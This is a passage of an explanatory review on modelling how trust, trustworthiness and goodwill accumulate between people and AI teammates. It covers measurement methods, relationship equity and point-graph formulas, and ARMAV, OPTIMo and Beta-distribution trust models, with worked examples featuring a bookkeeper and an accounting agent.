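# Modelling accumulated trust between people and AI teammates

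## What trust, trustworthiness and goodwill mean in a human–AI team

Accumulated trust is trust that builds up or wears away as parties deal with each other repeatedly. A human–AI team is usually defined as at least one person and one AI system (the agent) that have distinct roles, work towards a shared goal and depend on each other's work. The agent can keep a record of its dealings with a person (the partner) and use it to estimate how much the partner trusts it, how far it can rely on the partner, and how much goodwill there is between them. Organisational psychologists study trust between colleagues, researchers in human–computer interaction study people's trust in machines, and computer scientists build software agents that decide which other agents to rely on. These groups often do not talk to one another, as Tielman, Bailey and colleagues observe in *Multidisciplinary perspectives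 on human-AI team trust* (2026), and they use the word "trust" for different things.

Modelling accumulated trust has become more pressing now that some assistants remember people. An assistant that starts every session afresh has no shared history to model, even if its user remembers earlier sessions. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a user's past conversations. An assistant with that ability can have hundreds of conversations with the same person and draw on the earlier ones, but it would still have to estimate trust from them.

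### Trust and the act of relying

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Much that looks like trust doesn't meet this definition. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no sensible employee trusts that boss with bad news. People also cooperate without trust when a powerful manager would punish anyone who cheated them, because they then risk little. Similarly, when an employer has ordered everyone to accept an agent's output, a partner's cooperation with the agent is poor evidence of trust.

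The standard definition of trust in machines is similar. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or artificial, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Defining trust as an attitude rather than a willingness changes what a researcher asks. A cautious person can agree with "This system will help me", which expresses an attitude, but not with "I would let this system work unchecked", which expresses a willingness.

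Both definitions distinguish trust from reliance, which is the observable act of delegating a task, following advice or leaving work unchecked. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and takes the risk only if the trust is greater. A person whose trust in an agent stays the same may therefore let it format a report but not send a payment. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still leave it off because switching it on would take more time or effort than it saves.

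### Trustworthiness and calibration

Trustworthiness is how much someone deserves trust. Mayer and colleagues divide it into three parts. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any personal gain. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these and lack others, as Mayer and colleagues show with a would-be mentor. A highly skilled and honest mentor may have no attachment to a junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to them. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could damage the employee's career despite good intentions.

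Ability is easy to apply to machines, but the other two are harder. Lee and See adapt the three for automation as performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). On this reading, a user who credits an autopilot with good purpose is crediting its makers. Product and maker are harder to tell apart with a conversational assistant. Tielman and colleagues list as an open problem how to separate a person's trust in an AI system from their trust in the company that supplies it, or in the manager who brought it into the team.

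Trust is calibrated when it matches the other party's actual trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds trustworthiness. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust is trust that falls short of trustworthiness, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See, who give both examples, also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When it is poor, large changes in a machine's capability produce only small changes in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If an assistant summarises contracts well but adds up columns badly, a partner who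 holds one middling opinion of it will undertrust its summaries and overtrust its sums.

For this reason, Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". An agent that stores a single trust value per person does not record what it trusts that person to do.

Calibration also has limits as a goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports conflicting results on whether calibrated trust improves joint performance, and offers as a reason that it makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. A partner who knows when to overrule the agent gains little if they would have made the same mistake. Calibration is also hard to judge when trust and performance are measured in different units. If a partner rates an agent 5 out of 7 and the agent succeeds on 92% of its tasks, it is unclear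 whether the partner's trust is too high or too low. Tielman and colleagues treat how to compare the two as an open question, and a rating scale alone probably could not settle it.

### Three quantities an agent might store

In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust runs one way, from one person to another. An agent that keeps a record of a partner therefore needs at least two entries. One is its estimate of how much the partner trusts it. The other is its own trust in the partner, or artificial trust, which is a working estimate of how reliably the partner will do a given task. Some researchers object to this term because they hold that only humans can trust, and they prefer "expected reliability", but the calculation is the same under either name.

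Goodwill is treated separately here because it concerns how the person and the AI have treated each other, rather than any particular task. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) proposed the term "relationship equity" for a stored balance of that treatment, as a predictor of the goodwill between two actors. This balance describes the pair, whereas benevolence is a quality that one party sees in the other.

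Suppose an agent reconciles a small firm's accounts every week with Ana, a bookkeeper. For two months its totals are right, and Ana, who used to check every line, now signs them off after a glance, so the estimate of her trust in the agent should rise. Over the same weeks Ana enters the wrong supplier code four times, so the agent's trust in her to enter supplier codes should fall. Then the agent posts a list of her mistakes in a channel the whole office reads. The list is accurate and gives Ana no reason to doubt the totals, but it embarrasses her, and the goodwill drops.

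A single score that blended these might hardly change, and it would hide what the agent ought to do. The agent may need to prompt Ana to check occasionally, since she signs off quickly. It should add a validation step for the codes, apologise for the public list and use a private channel next time. A partner could also show the opposite pattern, thanking the agent and forgiving its slips but still rechecking every total.

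The word "shared" could mislead, because the agent holds the only written copy of the balance and Ana may have a quite different view of who has treated whom badly.

### What a rating at the end leaves out

Most studies of trust in machines have measured it with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view and illustrate its limitation with two trust curves that meet at one moment after taking different paths. For example, two people might both rate an agent 5 out of 7 on the last day, though one began at 7 and has been losing confidence since a run of errors, while the other began at 3 and has been gaining it. Knowing these histories would help predict their ratings next week.

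Guo and Yang also describe an imagined household robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical check-up. The person arrives to find that the doctor has moved the appointment. Trust will probably fall, and after many more reminders it will probably settle closer to the robot's actual trustworthiness. A final rating would record that settled level, but not the wasted journey or any habit the person formed of ringing the surgery first.

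History also shows what a given level of trust is based on. Mayer and colleagues argue that before two parties have any dealings, trust depends on the truster's general propensity to trust, so a high rating on the first morning reflects the human partner's disposition more than the agent's qualities. They expect integrity to matter most early on, when the truster has only reputation and observation to go on, and benevolence to matter more as the two gain direct experience of each other. Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. Two partners with equal ratings could therefore respond very differently to the agent's next mistake if one knows only its success rate and the other also understands how it works and what its makers built it to do.

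A snapshot also leaves out causes. When an employee does a job badly, a manager may blame a lack of skill, care or principle, and in Mayer and colleagues' model the outcome changes trust through whichever of these the manager settles on. A log of outcomes would record a late report the same way whether the agent hit a technical limit or put another user first, even though the two would damage trust differently.

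### Ways of measuring trust

Trust is a state of mind, so an agent or a researcher must infer it from evidence. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed thirty measures and sorted them into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. Checking that takes time or effort is a behavioural measure, but it should be treated separately because it supports different conclusions about trust than plain reliance does.

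Asking people about their trust is the most common way to measure it and comes closest to measuring the attitude itself. But the questions interrupt the work unless researchers wait until it is over, and then the answers depend on memory. Many of the instruments are also weak. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers used their own scales more than any other measure, often a single unvalidated question. The most cited published scale, a twelve-item checklist, is biased towards positive answers. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a finding that people understand the words in trust surveys differently and picture different things when they think of a robot.

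Distrust is the expectation that the other may act against one's interests. Many scales treat it as the low end of trust, but the National Academies committee sees merit in measuring it separately, because a person can think a system is highly capable and still suspect that someone has hacked it. On a single scale, that person might score in the middle, the same as someone with no opinion.

Short, frequent questions ease some of this. In one method, people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, so they can answer after every task. This works in a laboratory, but Tielman and colleagues conclude that constant questionnaires are not viable in a working team.

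Reliance needs no extra recording, because it is already in the agent's log. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that reliance and trust ratings generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely and is sometimes nearly zero. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot. The trust people reported differed so much from their behaviour that the experimenters coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

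Workload is one likely reason for such gaps. Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may rely on automation because they have no attention to spare. Self-confidence is another likely reason, since people tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than their own ability. A drop in self-confidence can therefore look exactly like a rise in trust. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, raise the general objection that two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy, and an observer cannot tell them apart from their behaviour alone.

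Checking is better evidence of distrust when it takes time or effort. If a partner can verify an answer with one click, a careful person will do so out of habit. Some experiments therefore add a delay, such as 30 seconds, to each check. A person who still checks repeatedly is showing doubt, or at least concern about the stakes. Concern about the stakes can't be fully ruled out, because an accountant may verify every figure in a tax return to comply with a strict law, even when working with a trusted colleague of twenty years. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people with too little to do may check routinely, so frequent checking can reflect boredom rather than distrust.

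Physiological signals could measure trust continuously without asking people questions, but so far they mostly track something broader than trust. Lower skin conductance goes with higher trust, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, but it also suggests lower mental load and less emotional arousal. Heart rate may reflect stress or workload. Stites and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures, behaviour and self-reports agreed little. They also describe a study of automated parking in which people looked longer at the system they said they trusted less. Gaze is a better candidate than heart measures for tracking trust because it directly shows where someone's attention goes.

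Brain recordings have not yet produced a dependable marker of trust either. Stites and colleagues recorded volunteers' brain responses as they watched a simulated machine-learning system do a simple visual task, which it got right either 90% or 60% of the time. A late response to the system's errors was larger when the system was more reliable, which is consistent with surprise at an unexpected failure. A previous study with nearly the same design had found an effect of reliability in an earlier response, but Stites and colleagues found no effect in that response. Their volunteers also had no decision to make and nothing to lose, so the task involved little trust by either standard definition.

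An office assistant that works through text cannot observe its partner's pulse or gaze, only what the partner types, accepts, edits and checks. If Ana approves nineteen out of twenty reconciliations without opening them, the agent can count the approvals, but it cannot determine how many came from trust unless it also has information about her deadlines, her other work and how a mistake would affect her.

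## Relationship equity as a running total of good and bad acts

Counting approvals shows an agent how much of its work Ana checks, but not how she feels about working with it. Relationship equity is a proposed way to track that feeling, and it grew out of research on robots. In *Trust Development and Repair in Human-Robot Teams*, de Visser, Pak and Neerincx (2017) called for research on how trust between people and robots develops and recovers, with urban search and rescue as the example. In 2020, de Visser and colleagues proposed a model of trust over the whole life of a team, centred on relationship equity. They use "robot" to include software with no body, so the model covers an office agent like Ana's.

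### From an act to a new balance

The model begins with an act by either party. A relationship act is any act that raises or lowers the balance, whether or not anyone meant it to. A relationship regulation act, such as an apology, is one meant to change the balance. The agent posted Ana's mistakes in a public channel to get the supplier codes fixed, but the post was still a relationship act because it embarrassed her.

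Next, someone assesses the act as positive or negative, and the balance changes. De Visser and colleagues' first of ten propositions is that a robot teammate should have access to a "relationship equity bank" that rises with each positive act and falls with each negative one, but they do not say by how much. The simplest rule is to add 1 for a good act and subtract 1 for a bad one, assuming that observers can agree on which acts are good and which are bad. If the agent catches a duplicate invoice, warns Ana a day early that the bank's data will be late, and then posts the list of her mistakes, the balance goes from 0 to 1, then to 2, then back to 1.

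The balance then affects how each party reads the next act. If Ana and the agent have got on well, she may put a curt message down to a busy morning; otherwise, she may take it as a rebuke. De Visser and colleagues also expect a high balance to absorb some trust violations.

This makes the balance unlike a bank account, where a £10 deposit adds £10 whatever the account already holds. If Ana would score the same message +1 in a good month and −1 in a bad one, the total depends partly on the agent's conduct and partly on what the total already was. A few unlucky acts in the first week could then lower the scores of many later ones. An agent that scores acts by a fixed rule would miss this effect, and one that tries to score them as Ana would needs her current view of it before it can update its estimate of that view.

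A single balance also doesn't show who did what. Ana could do ten favours for the agent and get none back, or each could do five for the other, and the total would be +10 both times. Equity theory, an older account of social exchange that partly inspired the name, distinguishes these cases because it defines a relationship as equitable when both partners have the same ratio of what they get out to what they put in. In that theory, an unequal ratio causes distress. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge the difference and define relationship equity mainly as accumulated benefits minus accumulated costs. An agent could keep both kinds of information by storing one total for its own acts and another for its partner's.

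### Formal and informal agreements

The balance also affects how the team organises its work. A work agreement is an explicit rule between two parties. De Visser and colleagues write it as a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and what the debtor owes the creditor once the condition holds. For example, the agent (debtor) owes Ana (creditor) a request for approval whenever a payment exceeds £1,000. Such rules reduce risk by limiting what each party may do alone.

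De Visser and colleagues predict that teams with low equity will write more of these rules. They expect teams with high equity to collaborate mostly informally, with unwritten habits of working together, jokes and the freedom to call each other out. A new team would therefore start with many rules and drop some as its equity grew.

This prediction would be hard to test because rules also exist for other reasons. An auditor may insist on approval for large payments however well Ana and the agent get on. Using the prediction as advice is also risky. Goodwill is poor evidence of skill, so if Ana drops the approval rule because the agent has been pleasant, she removes a check without learning anything about how it handles payments. The model reduces this risk somewhat, because its teams base their agreements on what they know of each other's capabilities as well as on their equity.

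Another proposition is that if one act provokes another like it, the resulting chain will tend to be positive when equity is high and negative when it is low. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that expressed vulnerability led the people in its group to do the same. Hostility can spread in the same way, with each party answering rudeness with more rudeness. Teammates can also fall out without hostility. If one works hard to make up for a mistake that the other never noticed, the first may be frustrated by the lack of response and the second may be baffled.

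### Two ways of correcting trust

The model has two loops that bring trust into line with trustworthiness. One of them, passive calibration, is learning from experience, and it works without either party trying to influence the other's trust. Each party predicts how trustworthy the other is, weighs the risk under the current agreements and adopts a "trust stance", which is how open it is to letting the other do a particular task. They work together, compare what happened with what they expected, and revise the stance and perhaps the agreements. If Ana assumes that the agent handles euro accounts as well as it handles sterling ones, and it then gets the exchange rate wrong twice, she will probably start checking the euro accounts.

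In active calibration, one party deliberately tries to adjust the other's trust. The agent estimates what Ana thinks of it, compares this with its own view of its performance, and acts if the two differ. Suppose the agent expects to get one in five euro reconciliations wrong, but Ana signs them off as quickly as the sterling ones. The agent could tell her that its euro work needs checking, which is called trust dampening. If she were rechecking sterling totals that are always right, it could try trust repair by showing her its record.

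Active calibration can only be as accurate as the agent's view of its own trustworthiness. De Visser and colleagues count a gap between an actor's self-confidence and its actual trustworthiness as a second form of miscalibration. An overconfident agent would see Ana's justified caution as undertrust and try to talk her out of it.

To decide when to act, the agent predicts whether its next act will violate her trust. De Visser and colleagues borrow four labels for the possible results from signal detection theory, which deals with telling real signals from noise:

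- In a hit, the agent expects a violation and one occurs. It can warn Ana beforehand and refer back to the warning afterwards.
- In a miss, a violation occurs that the agent did not expect. De Visser and colleagues think this may be the most common result in teams, and it is where repair matters most.
- In a false alarm, the agent warns Ana and then does the job well. The warning may make her more attentive, but repeated false alarms could lower her trust for no good reason.
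- In a correct rejection, the agent expects no violation and none occurs, so it need do nothing special.

They propose that hits and correct rejections make miscalibration less likely, while misses and false alarms make it more likely. They also propose that calibrated trust raises relationship equity and miscalibrated trust lowers it. These propositions connect the loops to the balance, so an agent that is open about its weaknesses should gain goodwill in the long run. In the short run the opposite could happen, because a partner who wrongly believes that an agent is excellent may be happy with it until something goes wrong.

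Another difficulty is that De Visser and colleagues count unusually good results as trust violations, along with bad ones, because both depart from what the partner expected. Yet they also describe a balance that grows when an act complies with trust and shrinks when an act violates it. Taken literally, this means an agent that solved a hard problem by luck would lose goodwill. Ana would more likely be delighted, and any loss of goodwill would come later, when she relied on the agent for a similar problem and it failed. A working version of the model would have to record separately whether an act was surprising and whether the partner welcomed it.

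### The point graph

The idea of a running balance comes from research on marriage. John Gottman and Robert Levenson used a method called the point graph in a 1992 study of what predicts whether couples later split up. An observer codes a couple's expressions as positive or negative, and the graph plots the running total of positive minus negative ones. The interaction is "regulated" if the line climbs, meaning the couple consistently produce more positive expressions than negative ones, and "non-regulated" if it falls. According to de Visser and colleagues, couples who keep up a surplus of positive behaviour do better in both the short and long term, even though some couples are much more intense than others.

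De Visser and colleagues use this graph to define relationship equity in two ways. In most of the paper, equity is the cumulative net result of the acts, which is the height of the graph at its latest point. When discussing measurement, however, they describe it as the area under the graph, which can give a quite different value.

Suppose each good act counts +1 and each bad act −1. An agent does five good things for Ana and then five bad ones. After each act the running total is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The total ends at 0, but the area under its graph, the sum of those ten heights, is +25. If the five bad acts come first, the total again ends at 0 but the area is −25. The table adds a ratio of good acts to bad ones and a few other histories. Its last two rows assume one act a day and sum the graph's daily heights.

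| History | Running total | Area | Good acts per bad act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five good acts, then five bad | 0 | +25 | 1 |
| Five bad acts, then five good | 0 | −25 | 1 |
| Good and bad alternating, five of each, good first | 0 | +5 | 1 |
| Five good acts on five days | +5 | +15 | undefined |
| The same, then ten days with no acts | +5 | +65 | undefined |

The area's one clear advantage is that it distinguishes histories that have the same total. But it grows whenever the running total is above zero, even if the latest act was bad, which contradicts the proposition that the balance should fall with each negative act. In the first row, the area is 15 after the five good acts, then goes to 19, 22, 24, 25 and 25 over the five bad acts that follow. In the second row, it keeps falling while the agent behaves well, from −15 to −25.

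The area adds up the running totals after each act, so older acts count more. In a history of ten acts, the first contributes to all ten totals and the last to only one, which gives the first ten times the weight. If Ana's goodwill worked like this, five insults this week would matter less to her than five favours from last month. Some people may give first impressions that much weight, but it is a strong assumption to build into a measure without evidence.

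Quiet periods cause another problem. If the horizontal axis shows time, an agent with a balance of +5 gains 5 units of area every day, even if Ana is on holiday, and one with a balance of −5 loses 5. Old relationships would end up with large positive or negative scores just because they are old. Plotting acts instead of days would stop the growth during a holiday, but then an observer who logs neutral acts would get a larger area than one who ignores them.

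The area definition seems to draw on a different measure. De Visser and colleagues cite *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017). Yang and colleagues wanted to measure a person's trust across their whole experience with a machine, and found that the average area under a curve of trust ratings captured this better than a rating at the end. Their curve shows trust at each moment, so dividing the area by the length of the experience gives an average rating. The point graph shows an accumulated total instead, so its area counts early acts repeatedly.

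Averaging would also partly help with the point graph. The histories in the first two rows would score +2.5 and −2.5 per act, which is easier to interpret than ±25. After five good acts the average height is 3, and during a holiday it would rise slowly towards 5 instead of growing without limit. But it would still change while nothing happened, and it would still keep rising throughout a long run of good acts.

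A ratio of good acts to bad ones avoids both kinds of growth. Ten good acts and two bad ones give a ratio of 5, and so do a hundred good acts and twenty bad ones, although the running totals are 8 and 80. A partner of two weeks can therefore be compared with a partner of two years. The ratio also distinguishes between relationships with the same total. Eleven good acts and one bad one give a total of +10, as do fifty good acts and forty bad ones, but the ratios are 11 and 1.25, and most people would rather be in the first relationship.

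Like the total, the ratio ignores the order of acts, and it is undefined until the first bad act. With twenty good acts on record, the first bad act gives a ratio of 20 and the second halves it to 10. Using the share of acts that were good would avoid these jumps, since it would fall from 100% to about 95% and then 91%. Neither measure reflects how much evidence there is. For example, the share is 100% after one good act or after a hundred.

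De Visser and colleagues' evidence from human teams concerns the ratio of good to bad acts. They report that Jung, Martelaro and Hinds found in 2015 that this ratio predicted both people's satisfaction with belonging to a group and the team's performance. The slope of the point graph fits this evidence well, because the average rise per act depends only on the ratio. The evidence does not particularly support using the area, or a total that grows for years. Two other papers that de Visser and colleagues cite also provide little support. Losada and Heaphy in 2004, and Fredrickson and Losada in 2005, used equations borrowed from fluid dynamics to tie the success of teams and people to positivity ratios. Brown, Sokal and Friedman showed in 2013 that the equations had no valid connection to the data, and *American Psychologist* then published a correction withdrawing the modelling in the 2005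 paper.

An agent's designer would probably be sensible to store the dated acts and compute a total, ratio or other measure from them when needed, because the history cannot be recovered from a stored total.

### Attempts to measure and test the balance

De Visser and colleagues state that their model was not ready for computational implementation, and that they deliberately did not specify how to measure trust because disciplines measure it so differently. They count this as a strength, since other researchers can fit their own measures and formulas to the framework. But it would also make the model hard to refute. If equity did not predict informal collaboration in an experiment, a defender could say that the experimenters had chosen the wrong formula for equity. The prediction that calibration will benefit everyone also depends on the assumption that teammates are sincere and benevolent.

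In a later version for human–AI teams, *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, De Visser, Momen and colleagues keep the same parts and again define relationship equity as the cumulative result of costs and benefits, but they don't repeat the area definition. They now define trust as a continuous process of setting and updating a policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations, rather than as a willingness to be vulnerable. They say the effort to quantify relationship equity is still under way.

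The later paper also describes an experiment that complicates keeping a separate balance for each pair. People supervised four automated agents that gave recommendations about images from drones. Three agents were always right. When the fourth was right only 70% of the time, people who received feedback on the agents' performance trusted the three perfect ones less, and checked them more, than people did when all four were perfect. If goodwill spreads in the same way, Ana's opinion of one agent could drop because of something another agent did, and nothing in the first agent's record would explain the drop.

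There is little direct evidence that people keep a running balance. For *Modeling the Impacts of Positive Interaction Frequency on Subjective Trust*, Jackson, Sharp and Shaw (2022) had people do a pattern recognition task with an autonomous agent, and varied the number and positivity of the interactions. Positivity was among the significant predictors of reported trust. This supports the first step of the model, in which good treatment affects trust, but it does not show that people carry a balance forward. A 2023 article by the same researchers in *Applied Ergonomics* comes closer, reporting that the frequency of positive and negative interactions influences relationship equity as well as trust in automation.

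Varying the frequency of good and bad acts can't show which formula is right, because it changes the total, the area and the ratio together. A better test would give everyone the same ten acts in different orders. The total and the ratio predict the same goodwill whatever the order, while the area predicts more goodwill when the good acts come first. If people felt less goodwill when the bad acts came last, all three formulas would be wrong.

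No published agent appears to keep the balance the 2020 model describes and use it to guide its behaviour. The closest system, for search and rescue robots, is described in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023). The paper cites the 2020 model for its long-term view of trust, but the system uses a team's history differently. It logs each message's sender, receiver, type, weight and time, and models how often each kind of message should occur, given the pair's past contacts, whether the sender is human, and how much the human trusts the robot.

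The system first learns the strength of these influences from an initial stretch of teamwork and a survey. It then infers trust from the messages, updating its estimate after each window of time with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The fitted model determines how the flow of messages bears on trust, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "What are you doing?" is a friendly question or a sign of suspicion. In a user study of a simulated rescue, robots that used these estimates to build and maintain trust did better on the task and were more acceptable to people than robots that did not take trust into account. Because Li and Zhang estimate trust rather than goodwill, their result does not show that an equity balance would work.

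The balance may also combine things that designers should keep apart. In the 2020 model, equity grows through social interaction and successful work. Khan (2026), in *What Are We Measuring?*, argues that trust in a robot and a social bond with it are independent. Trust is a judgement about reliability that can change after one failure, whereas a bond builds slowly through repeated positive contact. One of Khan's examples is a reading robot that researchers placed in family homes. Four years later, 18 of 19 families still had it and described it as a member of the household, although the children had outgrown it.

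A cheerful home robot that often fails to remind its owner about medicine and a curt one that always does could both reach a balance of +50, the first through enough pleasant chats and the second through enough correct reminders. The cheerful robot's owner may be relying on it out of affection, and Khan would have that robot make its failures plain or call in a carer. The curt robot's owner is in no such danger. An agent that looked only at the balance would treat the two owners alike, though the 2020 model also holds a separate trust stance for each task, which could reveal the difference. No one knows how often bonds and trust diverge like this, and Khan knows of no long-term study that has recorded signs of bonding alongside a validated measure of trust.

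## Estimating a person's trust from an agent's successes and failures

Researchers have made more progress on estimating trust than on estimating goodwill. Since the early 1990s they have built models that predict how much a user trusts a machine from a record of the machine's performance. With such a model, an agent could log whether each reconciliation was right and estimate from the log how much Ana trusts its work, instead of asking her for a rating every time.

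### Lee and Moray's time series

In 1992 Lee and Moray published a model based on people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with automatic controllers. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Lee and Moray first fitted a regression, which predicted trust from two things that happened on the same trial: the plant's efficiency (its output divided by its input) and whether a fault occurred. The regression had no memory, so a fault on one trial could not affect trust on the next. They then added the previous trial:

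T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the system's performance, F records whether there was a fault, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and the three φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial. The model is called ARMAV, for autoregressive moving average vector.

With invented values of 0.5 for φ₁, −2 for A₂ and 0 for φ₃, a single fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points. Half of the remaining loss carries over to each following trial, so trust is 1 point down on the next trial and half a point down on the one after. This fits Lee's (1992) finding, in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant affected trust over several trials.

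Lee also used a model of the same type to forecast what operators did. Trust, confidence in running the plant by hand, and each operator's individual bias together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers.

ARMAV would be awkward to use for an agent like Ana's. It requires a running measure of performance, and bookkeeping has no obvious equivalent of juice out divided by juice in. Its coefficients are also fixed, so a fault on the 500th trial lowers predicted trust as much as the same fault on the fifth. The equation doesn't limit the forecast to the rating scale either, so after enough good trials it could predict a trust of 11 out of 10, and the designer would have to cap it.

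### OPTIMo and the evidence of what people do

Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), from 2015, treats trust as a hidden variable. It uses the machine's performance to predict how trust will change, and the person's behaviour to help confirm or correct that prediction.

The fullest account is by Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*. A person supervised a simulated drone that was meant to follow a boundary on the ground, such as a highway or a coastline, and could take over the steering at any time. OPTIMo divided each session into short windows, typically of three seconds, and took in up to five pieces of information about each:

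- how well the robot was doing by its own reckoning, based on how often it failed to produce a steering command
- whether the person took over
- whether there was an outside reason to take over, such as a switch to a new boundary
- whether the person pressed a button to report that trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same
- a trust rating, if the person had just given one.

OPTIMo updates its trust estimate in two steps. First, it calculates the expected new trust as the sum of the old trust, a constant, a weight times the robot's current performance, and another weight times the change in performance since the last window. It adds some uncertainty around this value, which gives a range of plausible trust levels. Second, it adjusts the probability of each level based on what the person did. If the person took over with no outside reason, high levels become less likely and low levels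 more likely.

The model gives a probability for every level of trust between 0 and 1, so it can distinguish distrust from a lack of evidence. The curve has a narrow peak near 0 if the person distrusts the robot, and is spread widely if there is little evidence about the person. It can have two peaks when the evidence conflicts, for example when the robot keeps failing and an inattentive supervisor keeps reporting that trust has gone up.

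OPTIMo fits its weights to each person separately. For one supervisor, expected trust rose by 0.0064 in each window of good performance, fell by 0.0118 in the first window of a failure, and fell by 0.0089 in each further window until the robot recovered. Xu compares this to the adage that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain. But the same weights imply that trust recovers fairly quickly. The first good window after a failure adds 0.0093, because the improvement itself counts, and the next adds 0.0064, so two good windows, or six seconds, would more than make up for one bad one.

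Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people, mostly roboticists, using each person's first five sessions to fit the model and their last five to test it. Xu measured the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap between forecast and rating, with large misses counting more. On a scale from 0 to 1, OPTIMo's error was 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once a session. A version of ARMAV fitted to each person, using only information available during the task, had an error of 0.32. A single ARMAV fitted to everyone had an error of 0.14, but it used a measure of the drone's performance that a real robot would not usually have. Each person gave only five ratings in the test sessions, and OPTIMo's forecasts correlated significantly with those ratings for only a third of people.

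The study also gives a reason to include the person's behaviour. Trust ratings varied strongly with who the person was and how often they took over, but only weakly with how often the robot recorded a failure. This may be partly because the robot could not detect all its failures. A drone that confidently followed the wrong road would have recorded no failure, even though its supervisor would have taken over.

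The agent could treat Ana's edits like the takeovers. If she reopens a reconciliation and changes it, her trust is probably lower than the agent's clean record suggests. But the agent would need its own list of reasons for edits that are unrelated to trust, since a client may have asked for a different format.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang wanted a simpler model that fitted three earlier findings: trust now depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it settles down as people gain experience of the same machine. Their model needs only two running totals. One, α, stands for good experience and the other, β, for bad. Estimated trust is the good share of the whole:

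trust = α / (α + β)

The model adds a fixed amount w_s to α after each success and a fixed amount w_f to β after each failure. The starting values of α and β represent the person's trust before the first task.

The model is named after the beta distribution, a family of probability curves on the range from 0 to 1. It treats the person's next rating as a draw from the curve with parameters α and β, whose average is α/(α + β). The curve narrows as these two totals grow, so the model's predictions become more certain as experience accumulates. Unlike ARMAV, the model can't forecast a rating outside the scale.

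Suppose that for Ana α is 100, β is 50, w_s is 10 and w_f is 20. Her estimated trust is 100/150, or 0.667. If the agent gets the next reconciliation right, α becomes 110 and trust rises to 110/160, or 0.688. If the agent gets it wrong, β becomes 70 and trust falls to 100/170, or 0.588. The failure moves trust nearly four times as far as the success, although its weight is only twice as large, because trust is already well above the middle of the scale and has more room to fall than to rise.

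The table compares this with two other cases that use the same weights. In one, Ana has seen the agent complete 100 more tasks, 90 of them correctly. In the other, the user begins with low trust.

| Case | α | β | Trust now | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at the start | 100 | 50 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.588 |
| Ana after 100 more tasks | 1,000 | 250 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.787 |
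| A user with low trust | 45 | 105 | 0.300 | 0.344 | 0.265 |

After those 100 tasks, a failure lowers Ana's estimated trust by about 0.013 instead of 0.078. A long bad record would make the estimate just as hard to change as a long good one does. For the user with low trust, a success changes the estimate more than a failure does, even though w_f is twice w_s. With these weights and an α and β that sum to 150, a failure has the larger effect only when trust is above about 0.35.

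### Where trust settles

The model also predicts where trust will end up if the agent's reliability stays the same. Let r be the share of tasks it gets right. After n tasks it has had about rn successes and (1 − r)n failures, so α is about α₀ + rn·w_s and β is about β₀ + (1 − r)n·w_f, where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values. As n grows, the starting values become negligible beside the rest, and n cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains is

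long-run trust = r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

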